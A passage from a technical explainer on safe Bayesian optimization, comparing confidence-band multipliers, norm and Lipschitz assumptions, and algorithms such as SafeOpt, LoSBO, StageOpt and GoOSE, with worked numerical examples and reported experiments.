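With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 10 and δ = 0.05, the first formula gives β = √(2 + 1,500 × 148.7), or about 472. If the ten tests have an information gain of 5 and R = √λ, the determinant bound gives 1 + √(10 + 6.0), or about 5.0. Both values multiply the same standard deviation, so the newer band is more than ninety times narrower.

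With the same numbers and R = 1, Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula gives 5.2, but this is not directly comparable because their formula requires λ to be at least 1, and both σ and γ depend on λ. With a kernel of variance 1 and λ = 1, the information gain from ten tests is at most 3.5, so γ = 5 could not occur.

A fair comparison looks at the width of the band itself. Suppose that someone tests one point of the eleven-point grid four times, with the earlier kernel of length scale 0.2, noise of at most 0.1 in either direction, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. At the tested point, the band extends this far each way:

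| Rule for β | λ | β | σ | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | 480 | 0.05 | 24 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1 | 1.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 0.01 | 4.46 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Constant | 0.01 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The band with the smallest multiplier in the table is the second widest. Most of that width comes from the nominal noise, since the determinant bound would also give 0.57 if the user set λ = 1. Readers can therefore infer little about the width of an algorithm's band from "β = 3" unless they also know λ.

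The first formula's margin of 24 is useless here because the user has already assumed that the function's norm is at most 1, which under this kernel keeps its values between −1 and 1. Even if β stayed at 472, the user would need more than 2,200 tests at one point before the margin fell below 1. Sui and colleagues warned that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

Checking a formula against a simple case before copying it can reveal errors. The 2021 paper omits the factor 1/√λ from its bound, and the 2024 paper restores it. When λ is below 1, the 2021 version combines the multiplier for λ = 1 with the smaller standard deviation for the λ actually used. In the four-test example, it gives β = 1.28 and a half-width of 0.064. Suppose the true function is zero and each noise value is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. When all four values have the same sign, the prediction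 is off by almost 0.1, which is more than the half-width. The band therefore misses the function in 12.5% of cases, although δ permits only 5%.

The same omission affects the paper's numerical results. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe drew 50 random functions and generated 10,000 data sets for each, with 50 measurements per set and noise of standard deviation 0.5. For the squared-exponential kernel, their β averaged 4.20 at δ = 0.1 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. If λ matched the true noise variance of 0.25, the missing factor would double the noise part of β. The bands nevertheless contained the function in every repetition. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe caution against reading too much into such results, because randomly drawn functions may seldom include the difficult ones. Reducing δ a thousandfold raised the average β by only 0.68, so there is little to gain from accepting a large δ.

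### Whether a narrower band is possible

The log-determinant grows as data come in, and so does β. If an experimenter fixes all the tests in advance, a multiplier that grows only logarithmically with the number of tests is enough for suitable kernels. In 2021, Vakili and colleagues asked, as an open problem, whether something similar could hold when each test depends on earlier results.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) proved in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* that a much narrower band cannot hold for every kernel. They constructed a problem with two input coordinates in which the true function is a straight line in the first. The second coordinate follows a fixed schedule, and a rule chooses the first based on the noise in earlier measurements, which makes errors accumulate in the estimated slope. With enough tests, the error at a point chosen in advance is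 at least a constant times B + (R/√λ)√γ standard deviations, with probability at least 6/11. This lower bound matches the existing formulas up to constant factors.

The result concerns the worst-case kernel and the worst-case way of choosing tests. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether the √γ term is necessary for the squared-exponential or Matérn kernels alone, which most safe-exploration work uses. SafeOpt's selection rule is also not designed to produce the worst case, so a proof specific to that rule might permit a narrower band. Nobody has yet given such a proof, so a user who wants a guarantee today has to use the wider band that covers the general case.

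Constant factors still matter in practice, and researchers have made progress on them. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, compute the confidence bounds at each input by solving an optimization problem. They prove that their bounds are always tighter than earlier ones in the same setting, and GP-UCB needs a comparable amount of computation with them. GP-UCB also performed better with these bounds, but it has no safety constraint, so this does not measure how much faster a safe search would expand. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) assumes a limit on the total energy of the noise. Its band has the same form as the GP bands, except that the noise variance in the formula depends on the input where the prediction is made. Liu and Kok, in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via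 Chaining*, aim to capture a GP model's global behaviour in expectation rather than to cover one fixed function with probability 1 − δ.

The SafeOpt guarantee still depends on B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates B from data, but this requires a further assumption about how the estimate relates to the true norm.

### The usual shortcut

Fiedler et al. list the constants that earlier work used for β. Berkenkamp et al. and Turchetta et al. set it to 2, Helwa et al. and Baumann et al. to 3, and Sukhija et al. to 4. Using a constant was originally understandable, because the formulas then in common use gave bands too wide to certify anything.

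It is hard to say what such a constant assumes about the function. When R = √λ and δ = 0.05, the noise part of the determinant bound is 2.45 before the first test, so a constant of 2 is too small for any B, even zero. A constant of 4 is large enough only if B is at most 0.54 after the four tests above, and this limit falls as more data arrive. A constant band may still hold, because the bound is conservative for most functions, but this theorem cannot justify it.

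A wide band has a drawback too, because SafeOpt needs more tests before it can move beyond the seed. In the eleven-point example, the seed has a true value of 0.6, and with L = 2 its lower limit must reach 0.2 before SafeOpt can certify the next grid point. Suppose that the measurements average exactly 0.6. With β = 2, one test is enough. With the determinant bound at δ = 0.05, SafeOpt needs 2 tests if the user enters B = 1, 12 tests if B = 10, and 36 tests if B = 20. With B = 20, an experimenter with a budget of 30 flights would never leave the seed.

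### A million runs of each version

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the confidence band on its own, using 100 random functions of norm 10 on the interval from 0 to 1 and a squared-exponential kernel. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets and checked whether a band with β = 2 contained the whole function. It failed on an average of 2,727 data sets per function. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band was reliable for some functions and very poor for others.

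They then ran complete searches on 100 such functions, 10,000 times each, starting from two safe points. The sound version of SafeOpt used the determinant bound. They also tested their own method, LoSBO, which uses a known Lipschitz constant and noise limit to certify points as safe, and uses the GP only to choose among those points. The last column gives the final result on a normalized scale, where higher is better.

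| Version | Never started | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Sound β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Sound β, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Sound β, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO, β = 2 | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With β = 2, about one run in 25 tested an unsafe point. For the worst function, more than one run in four did, even though the kernel and the Lipschitz constant were valid. Users do not know which kind of function their real equipment has.

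The second row shows why the average failure rate isn't enough to judge a safety claim. The team set δ to 0.01 when they described this experiment, so the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% for every function within the norm bound. With B = 2.5, one function failed in 13.38% of runs, although the average rate was 0.859%.

With the correct B, a million runs produced no violations, although δ allowed up to 10,000. The band was thus far wider than necessary for these functions, and its width kept 30.40% of runs from ever starting to explore. Doubling B raised this to 68.34%. A cautious user therefore cannot simply enter a very large norm bound, because the search would then stay safe mainly by not exploring.

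LoSBO avoided this trade-off, with no violations and the best final performance. The performance is the more useful finding, because LoSBO's safety was expected. The team gave it a valid Lipschitz constant and twice the true noise limit, and under those conditions it cannot certify an unsafe point. Its β of 2 affects only which certified point it tests next, so a wrong value can waste experiments but cannot make them unsafe. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has not been proven to explore everything within reach.

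All of these functions had a single input, and all the algorithms certified points with the Lipschitz rule. Many implementations use only the lower confidence limit, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did on the drone, so the 3.95% rate does not apply to them.

### What a clean record supports

Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant band can be a useful heuristic, and they cite the successes of Berkenkamp, Baumann, Sukhija and their colleagues. They object that the search is meant to avoid unsafe trials, and finding a good constant by trial and error may involve them. A user could instead choose the constant from experience with other machines, but Fiedler and colleagues call this cautious Bayesian optimization, which lowers the risk without a stated limit on it.

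That choice is reasonable when a failure only breaks a propeller. It supports an empirical claim about how often runs are unsafe on similar tasks with the same kernel, nominal noise and kind of seed set.

Such a claim also needs many more runs than most hardware studies can perform. If the true rate were 3.95%, as in the simulations, a single run would have no violations 96% of the time. Even on the worst function, it would have none 71% of the time. An experimenter would need 75 independent runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3.95%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. The drone's 30 safe flights were all part of the same run, so they count as one.

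## Where the kernel, norm bound and Lipschitz constant come from

The determinant bound requires a kernel, a norm bound B and a noise level, and SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L. The user has to choose all of these before the first trial, because any experiments to tune them would have to be safe too.

### The kernel family

The kernel family determines what shapes the function may have, and an engineer can often tell something about the shape from the mechanism. The squared-exponential kernel, for example, allows no kinks or jumps. But a motor that reaches its maximum torque puts a kink in the response, and a walking robot that may or may not stumble can produce a jump.

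The choice also changes what B means. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, give the exact norms of some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1, under three Matérn kernels:

| Function | Roughest kernel | Middle kernel | Smoothest kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | 1.53 | infinite | infinite |
| x² | 1.59 | 3.23 | 3.59 |
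| sin(2πx) | 4.50 | 21.2 | 64.7 |

The absolute value function has a kink at 0, so no B is large enough for it under the two smoother kernels. If a user switches from the roughest kernel to the smoothest and keeps the same B, that B will be fourteen times too small for the sine wave.

Researchers disagree about how restrictive the choice of family is. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* calls it generally non-restrictive, because functions from many common kernel spaces can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily well. Fiedler and colleagues reply that the theorems need the function itself to belong to the space, which is a much stronger condition. Their objection is more relevant here because the norms of approximations to a kinked function grow without limit as the approximations get closer, so the user still has no value to enter for B.

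Fiedler and colleagues also tested the effect of using the wrong kernel family by generating functions with a Matérn-3/2 kernel and searching them with a squared-exponential kernel of the same length scale. The searches performed about as well as with the right kernel, and they suspect that a correct length scale matters more than the family. They give no count of unsafe runs for this test, so it provides little evidence about safety.

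### The length scale

Users can often estimate the length scale from experience with a similar machine or from a simulation. Stenger and colleagues describe how to build a fast approximate model of the system into the GP.

An error in the length scale also makes B wrong. A single squared-exponential bump with length scale 0.2 and height 1 has norm 1. If the user enters a length scale of 0.28, the norm of the same bump is 1.9. The norm is infinite for length scales from about 0.283 upwards, so a user who doubles the length scale cannot correct the error by raising B. Matérn kernels are less sensitive to this error. With the Matérn-3/2 kernel and one input, quadrupling the length scale roughly triples the norm of a single bump, and no function's norm grows by more than a factor of eight.

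Fiedler and colleagues repeated their simulations with Matérn functions and a GP length scale four times too long, keeping a valid Lipschitz constant and δ = 0.01. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the average across functions cannot exceed the rate for the worst function. If either is correct, at least one function had unsafe trials in more than 9% of its runs, although the theorem would have allowed 1%.

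SafeOpt and LoSBO both performed worse with a length scale five times too short than with one that was too long. A user is likely to notice when the length scale is too short, because the certified set hardly grows. When it is too long, the search looks efficient until a reading falls outside the band.

The usual remedy in Bayesian optimization is to refit the length scale as data come in, choosing the value that makes the results so far most probable. This is dangerous when all the data come from a small safe region. Suppose two tests 0.1 apart both give y = 1, with the noise variance of 0.01 used earlier. The best-fitting length scale is then infinite, so the model predicts a constant function. With β = 2, the model's lower confidence limit is 0.85 at every setting, so with a threshold of 0 the algorithm would certify the entire search space as safe after two tests.

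There is little theory on how to learn the length scale safely. Fiedler and colleagues note that guarantees for GPs with refitted parameters are only slowly emerging. Berkenkamp and others have developed methods for ordinary Bayesian optimization that cope with a wrong kernel, but these may test unsafe points. One partial safeguard is to let each refit shorten the length scale but never lengthen it. This would prevent the failure after two equal readings, but it does not help if the starting value is too long.

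### Why nobody knows the norm

Even with the right kernel, the user still needs a value for B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known expressions for the norm and found none that can be used to derive an upper bound from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases.

For kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, the squared norm adds up the function's strength at each frequency, giving more weight to high frequencies. With the squared-exponential kernel and length scale 0.2, a ripple of wavelength 0.2 counts about 170 million times as much as an equally strong wave of wavelength 1. A ripple with one ten-thousandth of the main wave's amplitude can therefore contribute more to the squared norm than the main wave. No ordinary experiment would detect such a ripple, and it would rarely matter for safety, but it can make the user's norm bound B invalid.

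A tempting shortcut is to fit a curve through the data and calculate its norm. Without noise, the standard GP prediction is the function of smallest norm that passes through all the measured values. The true function f passes through them too, so its norm cannot be smaller. If s is the fitted curve, then

‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f − s‖²

The data determine only the first term. Adding to f a multiple of a function that is zero at every tested point leaves the measurements unchanged but can make the norm arbitrarily large.

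In the earlier example with length scale 0.2, a single measurement of 1 gives a fitted curve of norm 1, but a function that passes through this measurement and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.1 has a norm of at least 2.1. A user who sets B = 1 after the first measurement could therefore underestimate the norm by more than a factor of two.

With noise, the curve's norm is not even a reliable lower limit on the true norm, because the curve also passes through the measurement errors. Suppose the true function is zero everywhere, so its norm is 0, and two tests 0.05 apart give +0.1 and −0.1. The curve through these two values has norm 0.81.

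### Why safe data are not enough

Estimating L or B from experiments is circular if the experiments must be safe, because the user needs the constant to certify new points but can only collect data at certified ones. Fiedler and colleagues reject existing methods of estimating Lipschitz constants for this reason. The function may also behave differently outside the safe region. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) expect it to be least smooth in unsafe regions, where the system may become unstable.

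A Lipschitz constant estimated from the slope at the seed can be far too small. Suppose a controller has one setting, k, and the error t seconds after a disturbance is e^(−kt). The score is minus the integral of the squared error over the first five seconds, and the safety threshold is −2. At the seed, k = 1, the score is about −0.5 and its slope is about 0.5. A user who measures this slope exactly and doubles it for caution enters L = 1. The Lipschitz rule then certifies as safe every setting from k = 1 down to k = −0.5, where the error grows over time and the score is about −147.

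Data from safe settings provide a partial check on the assumed Lipschitz constant L. If the noise never exceeds E in magnitude, readings at two settings a distance d apart can differ by at most L·d + 2E, so a larger difference shows that L or E is too small. Even if no readings differ by more than this, L may be too small for settings nobody has tried.

### Estimates with a probability attached

Tokmak and his co-authors have tried to estimate B anyway and to prove something about the estimate. Both of their methods generate many random functions that agree with the data so far, up to noise, and use the norms of these functions to estimate how large the true norm might be.

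In *PACSBO*, B must be at least the average of these norms plus a margin that shrinks as the computer generates more functions. The proof assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such functions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* instead assumes that the true norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is then unlikely to exceed nearly all the others, so B can be one of the largest norms in the sample. With 89 random functions, for example, the theorem gives 99.9% confidence that B is large enough with probability at least 90%. A neural network also predicts the norm, but it can only raise the estimate, and the guarantee does not depend on it.

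Both methods remove the need to guess B, but they require an assumption about how the true function compares with artificial ones, which the user decides how to generate. In one illustration, *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* builds each random function from 500 kernel bumps, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Before any data come in, such a function has a norm of about 13, and doubling the range of the coefficients doubles the norm. With few tests, the estimate therefore depends mostly on how the user generates these functions. The true function in the illustration has norm 5, so the estimate would be too high, which is safe. For a true function of norm 50, the same settings would give an estimate far too low, at least until the tests had revealed most of the function's variation.

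Both methods also estimate separate norms for smaller regions around the tested points. This helps whether or not the estimates are right, because a function's norm on part of the search space is never larger than its norm on the whole space. A steep drop far outside the certified set therefore need not slow the search within it.

Tokmak and Fiedler are also co-authors of the 2026 paper by Wenzel and colleagues, which states that no reliable estimation method with a solid theoretical foundation existed before. Their approach measures the function on finer and finer grids and calculates the norm of the fitted curve each time. These norms rise towards the true norm. If the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory predicts how quickly the gap closes as the grid spacing h shrinks, so the computer can fit

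‖s‖² ≈ c − c′h^b

and use the square root of c as the estimate. A second algorithm adds up limits on all the remaining increases to estimate an upper bound.

For sin(2πx) under the smoothest of the three Matérn kernels, the two algorithms estimated the norm at 64.73 and 65.03, and the true norm is 64.69. Wenzel and colleagues write that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound in their tests, but their results contain one exception, an estimate of 4.49873 against a true norm of 4.49880. They also tested the first algorithm on a controller for a chemical reactor, where it estimated a norm of about 46. The resulting error limits, for a curve fitted to only 50 points, held at every point they checked on a 100 by 100 grid.

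To reach this accuracy, the algorithms need noise-free values on a dense grid, with up to 513 points for one input and 6,561 for two, and every point must be safe to evaluate. A safe search can't collect such data. The method therefore suits a function that a computer can evaluate, such as an existing control law that someone wants to replace with a faster approximation. A user with a good simulator could apply the method to it, but would have to assume that the real machine's norm is no larger than the simulator's. The theory covers Matérn kernels but not the squared-exponential kernel.

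### A slope limit instead of a norm

LoSBO does without B. Suppose the latest test, at x′, gave the reading y, and the noise is never larger than E in either direction. LoSBO adds to the certified set every setting x for which

y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h

The noise is at most E, so f(x′) ≥ y − E. The function cannot fall by more than L·d(x′, x) between x′ and x, so f(x) ≥ y − E − L·d(x′, x), which is at least h. This proof does not involve δ, so every trial is certain to be safe if L and E are valid.

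On the eleven-point grid, with L = 2 and E = 0.1, one reading of 0.6 at the seed is enough to certify every grid point from 0.3 to 0.7. When B = 10, SafeOpt with the determinant bound needs 12 tests at the seed to certify even the next grid point.

The GP plays no part in certification, so the user may refit the kernel and the length scale at any time. The safety guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the norm bound B or on the assumption that the function belongs to the kernel's space. It still requires the Lipschitz constant L, as SafeOpt did, and the main new requirement is a hard limit on the noise.

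In return, LoSBO loses some information, because its rule uses repeated readings one at a time instead of averaging them as a GP does. A hundred tests at one setting therefore certify no more settings as safe than the highest reading would alone.

### Can an engineer supply L?

Fiedler and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to ask practitioners for a slope limit, because it bounds how sensitive the outcome is to the settings and control engineers have worked with such limits for decades. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are usually unknown as well, and that estimating L is itself delicate.

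In the main experiments on LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues found L by evaluating each function on a fine grid and adding 10% to the steepest slope. A user with a real machine cannot do that. The results therefore show how well LoSBO works with a nearly perfect L, but not how often an engineer could supply one.

If the function is continuous and the straight line between two settings stays within the search space, L only has to be valid where the function is safe. Suppose the rule certifies an unsafe setting from a safe one. The function must first fall to h somewhere on the line between them, and it can only fall that far over the shorter distance if its slope exceeds L somewhere in the safe region. In the example with e^(−kt), the slope is 25 at k = 0 and about 99,000 at k = −1, but the score falls to the threshold at k = 0.22, where the slope is 6.6. Any L above 6.6 is therefore large enough.

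Finding this 6.6 still requires a formula or a simulation for settings close to the danger, and a user with neither knows only that the slope at the seed is 0.5. For the drone, an engineer would have needed to know how quickly the flight score changes with the two controller values, which the manufacturer's software made impossible to calculate. Engineers are most likely to be able to get L from physics when they already have a decent model, and then they have less left to learn by experiment.

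The Lipschitz constant L is still a better number to depend on than the norm bound B, because an engineer can explain where L came from, compare it with a model and ask a colleague whether it is plausible. None of this is practical for B. But if L is too small, LoSBO is no safer than SafeOpt with a bad kernel.

### The noise limit

Noise is the easiest of the inputs to study safely, because the user can repeat a seed setting as often as necessary. Sensor specifications also help. If the user assumes too little noise, the band or LoSBO's margin is too narrow, but the user can often detect the error from the scatter of repeated readings. Assuming too much noise requires extra tests.

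Repeated readings cannot establish a hard limit on the noise, however. After 30 independent readings at one setting, the chance that the next will be higher than all of them is 1 in 31. If the noise is Gaussian, no finite E bounds it. With E equal to three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of 30 readings is too high by more than E is about 4%. LoSBO's safety guarantee then holds only with some probability, which the user has to calculate separately.

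Even a valid E can cause false alarms. If E equals the true noise limit, LoSBO may test a setting whose value is only just above h and obtain a reading below h. An operator may then stop the machine even though the trial was safe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest doubling E, which makes the search more cautious. Their proof also holds if the noise limit varies between settings or over time.

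Such variation matters because a machine may behave much less repeatably near instability than at the seed. Tokmak and colleagues address this with scenario programming, a method that turns random samples into limits with a stated reliability. In each round, the computer draws values from a noise model and takes the largest as the limit. With one safety function and the paper's settings, this takes 71 draws in the first round and 135 in the thirtieth. The computer then uses the limits from all rounds to calculate β. This allows noise that has heavy tails or depends on the setting, but the user must have a noise model to sample from, and the method still assumes that B is known.

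In one test, the noise grew with the setting and had heavier tails than a Gaussian. The new band stayed safe, while the standard one led to an unsafe trial. But the team had given the standard band a noise level of 0.00001, when the real noise had a standard deviation of about 0.02 at a setting of 0.1. The test shows the effect of badly underestimating the noise, and the same failure might have occurred with Gaussian noise. The new limit can also fail, with a probability of up to 10% in each round.

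### A distribution over functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies the same sampling idea to the unknown function itself. The user specifies a recipe for random functions, such as a weighted sum of chosen shapes with random weights. In each round, the computer draws many functions from the recipe, adjusts each to agree with the data up to noise, and takes the lowest and highest values at each setting as the edges of the band. The method needs neither B nor L, and the band can allow for jumps if the chosen shapes include them.

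The basic theorem requires 21,338 random functions for a grid of 1,000 settings. In the paper's example, only 41 of them touched the edge of the band. A refined version of the theorem counts such functions after sampling and reached the same stated reliability with a final sample of 674. The team then tuned two controller values on a real pendulum in 20 trials, none of them unsafe.

The assumption that replaces B is strong, because the real function must be a random draw from exactly the distribution that the computer samples. The guarantee therefore no longer covers each fixed machine. In the simulated search, the true function did come from that distribution, and the team leaves the effect of using a wrong distribution to future work. The guarantee also applies to each trial separately, so with the 10% failure probability used in the simulated search, it would permit an average of two unsafe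 trials in a run of 20.

If a few unsafe trials are acceptable, a user can also choose a weaker guarantee. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) criticizes the strict assumptions behind SafeOpt's guarantee and aims to limit the number of unsafe settings tried over the whole search. That may suit a recommendation system, where a bad suggestion does little harm, but not a machine that a single bad trial could destroy.

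## Choosing the next safe experiment

SafeOpt always tests the most uncertain of its expanders and possible maximizers, even when a larger certified set could not improve the result. Suppose the user of the eleven-point grid wants to maximize a separate performance score, and tests so far show that every point right of 0.7 scores worse than the seed. Certifying 0.8 would then be pointless, but 0.7, like 0.3 in the earlier example, remains an expander however often SafeOpt tests it. On real equipment, each of these tests requires a flight or a session with a patient.

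Most later algorithms certify points as safe in much the same way as SafeOpt and differ only in how they choose among those points. A wrong kernel or confidence-band multiplier is therefore as dangerous for these algorithms as it is for SafeOpt.

### Several safety functions

In 2016, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig extended SafeOpt to an objective f and several safety functions g₁, g₂ and so on, each with its own threshold hᵢ and Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. A new point x′ now needs a certificate for every safety function. For each i there must be a certified point x with

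lowᵢ(x) − Lᵢ·d(x, x′) ≥ hᵢ

The certificates may come from different points, so a test at one setting can show that a drone's tilt is safe and a test at another can show that its speed is safe.

The bands for all the safety functions must hold at once. A user can ensure this by dividing δ equally among the functions, which widens the bands only slightly. With three safety functions and B = 1, the determinant bound for β in the earlier four-test example rises from 4.46 to 4.77. Having to certify several functions slows the search more, because the function closest to its threshold limits how far the certified set can grow.

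This version of SafeOpt compares the widths of intervals for different functions, including the objective, so the user has to put the functions on comparable scales first. If the user records one function in millimetres instead of metres, its intervals become a thousand times wider, and SafeOpt will choose nearly all its tests to learn about that function.

### Expanding first and optimizing later

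In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) split the search into two stages to avoid comparing the objective with the safety functions. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first tests only expanders, choosing the most uncertain one each time, until none has a confidence interval wider than ε. It then runs an ordinary optimizer such as GP-UCB on the certified set. GP-UCB would rarely sample the edge of that set, but the first stage has already explored it.

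The guarantee for the first stage has the same form as SafeOpt's, including the large bound t*. A second theorem limits how many more trials the optimizer needs to come within a chosen distance of the best score in the certified set. StageOpt is thus no faster in theory, but it can use different kinds of measurement in the two stages. In a medical trial, for example, the first stage needs only a report of whether a treatment is comfortable, and the second can use the patient's comparisons between treatments.

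Sui and Zhuang's team compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid, with 30 sets of functions per scenario, ten seeds for each set and 100 trials per run. StageOpt expanded the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. But the safety functions had a tenth of the objective's amplitude, and rescaling them might have helped SafeOpt.

The team also used StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for spinal stimulation in one tetraplegic patient, who made 564 gripping attempts over ten weeks. None of the patterns was unsafe. The physicians were confident that the search had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400, the results were better than with the physicians' own best pattern. If a patient had stopped at 200 trials, most of them would have gone toward expanding the safe region. StageOpt assumes that the patient's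 response stays the same, so recovery during the ten weeks could explain part of the improvement.

### Exploring only on request

StageOpt explores everything it can safely reach before it optimizes. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, which explores only when a separate optimizer proposes a point that is not yet certified as safe. The optimizer can be an existing algorithm that ignores safety.

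GoOSE keeps a certified set and an optimistic set, which contains every point that might still become certified if the safety function were as high as the band permits, less a margin ε. The optimizer proposes a point from the optimistic set. If the point is certified, GoOSE tests it. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified points by how useful they would be as steps towards the proposal, and finds the highest-ranked ones that a single further test might certify. It then tests the most uncertain point that could certify one of them. It repeats this process until the proposal is certified or leaves the optimistic set, and then the optimizer proposes a new point.

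In the opening example, GP-UCB would not propose 0.8, because even an optimistic estimate of the performance score there is too low. GoOSE would therefore not run tests to certify it. If GP-UCB did propose 0.8 and ε were 0.1, GoOSE would stop treating tests at 0.7 as potentially useful for certifying 0.8 once the upper limit at 0.7 fell below 0.3.

GoOSE needs at most about as many safety tests as the bound in SafeOpt's theorem, whatever ranking the user chooses. It needs that many only if the optimizer keeps proposing points that require them. After those tests, the optimizer performs as well as if it had been given the final certified set from the start.

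Turchetta and colleagues combined GoOSE with GP-UCB and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one input and 10 of two. They measured the average shortfall from the best reachable score over all trials, and GoOSE reduced it fastest. Its advantage was larger with two inputs, where the certified set has a longer boundary for the other algorithms to explore. This measure penalizes every low-scoring test, so it suits medical uses where each trial affects the patient, but it does not show that GoOSE's final setting was better.

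The same method can plan a route through a decision process, in which an agent moves between neighbouring states and must also be able to get back safely. On 800 artificial maps, GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements to find a safe path than SafeMDP, an earlier algorithm that explores without regard to the goal. Turchetta and his co-authors then simulated a Mars rover on terrain from 16 real locations. The rover can climb slopes of 30°, and they set the limit at 25°. The third algorithm in their comparison was SEO, by Wachi and colleagues, which tries to keep the cost of exploration low:

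| Result as a share of SafeMDP's | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO is therefore the better choice when reducing driving distance matters more than reducing computing time, but it may fail to find a path that exists. The team tuned the kernel for each location with 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map. A satellite could supply these safely for a rover, but few other applications have such a source. As in much of this literature, they set β to 3 and certified points without a Lipschitz constant, so the results measure efficiency but do not test the theorem.

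### Measuring what a test would reveal

SafeOpt, StageOpt and GoOSE prioritize points with wide intervals, but a wide interval is only an indirect sign that a test will help to certify other points. Bottero, Luis and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022), directly calculate how much a reading at a certified point x would reduce, on average, the uncertainty about whether another point z is safe. Their algorithm compares all such pairs and tests the x from the pair with the largest reduction.

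They measure this uncertainty by its entropy. If the GP's prediction at z lies exactly on the threshold, safe and unsafe are equally likely and the entropy is one bit. If the prediction is two standard deviations above the threshold, the entropy is only about 0.16 bits, so there is little left to learn.

Unlike choosing the widest interval, choosing the test with the largest information gain takes measurement noise into account. Suppose that two certified points both have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8 with a point z whose prediction lies on the threshold. Under the approximation, one test gains 0.36 bits at the first point if the noise there has standard deviation 0.1, but only 0.06 bits at the second if the noise there has standard deviation 1. SafeOpt would rank the two points equally because their intervals are equally wide.

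In a later paper, Bottero and colleagues added a second measure, which is how much information a test would give about the best score in the certified set. The algorithm tests the certified point with the highest value of either measure. The method again works best when the objective and the safety function have similar scales.

The method needs no Lipschitz constant and can search a continuous range of settings, as Bottero and colleagues stress in the 2026 final version. But choosing each experiment requires searching over x and z together, which doubles the number of dimensions. The convergence result described earlier also covers only finite grids.

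According to the 2022 theorem, if the certified set stops growing, the standard deviation eventually falls below any chosen level throughout the set. The theorem's bound on the number of tests is far too large to be useful for planning. With a noise variance of 0.01 and predictions between −1 and 1, the bound for reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 exceeds 10²¹ tests. The bound is this large because a point well above the threshold has almost no entropy left, so the algorithm may leave it untested for a very long time.

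In practice, the rule performed much better than this. On 100 random functions of two inputs, it expanded the certified set at least as fast as StageOpt, whichever Lipschitz constant StageOpt used. However, it did about as well as the imaginary-measurement rule that Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their drone, which suggests that most of the gain over StageOpt came from not needing a Lipschitz constant. The information measure itself made more difference when the noise varied between regions. In tests with nine and ten settings, Bottero and colleagues' algorithm got closer to the best safe value than either of the other rules, because it could favour the less noisy region.

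### When more is always riskier

Sometimes the user knows in advance that increasing a variable increases the danger. The toxicity of many drugs rises with the dose, for example, although their benefit may peak at a moderate dose. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) uses this knowledge in an algorithm called M-SafeOpt. A trial is safe if the danger g stays at or below a limit. The algorithm assumes that g rises with one variable s, such as the dose of one drug, and that s = 0 is safe for all values of the other settings x.

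For each x, the algorithm finds the highest dose it can certify as safe. Every lower dose is then safe too. The algorithm also needs the fastest rate at which the benefit can rise with s and the slowest rate at which the danger can rise.

Suppose the highest certified dose for some x is 0.4, the danger there is at least 0.7, and the limit is 1. Suppose also that each unit of dose adds at least 1 to the danger and at most 1 to the benefit. The danger must then reach the limit by a dose of 0.7. If the benefit at 0.4 is at most 0.5, it is at most 0.8 at any higher safe dose. If another combination already guarantees more than 0.8, and no certified dose for this x could match it, M-SafeOpt permanently stops exploring x.

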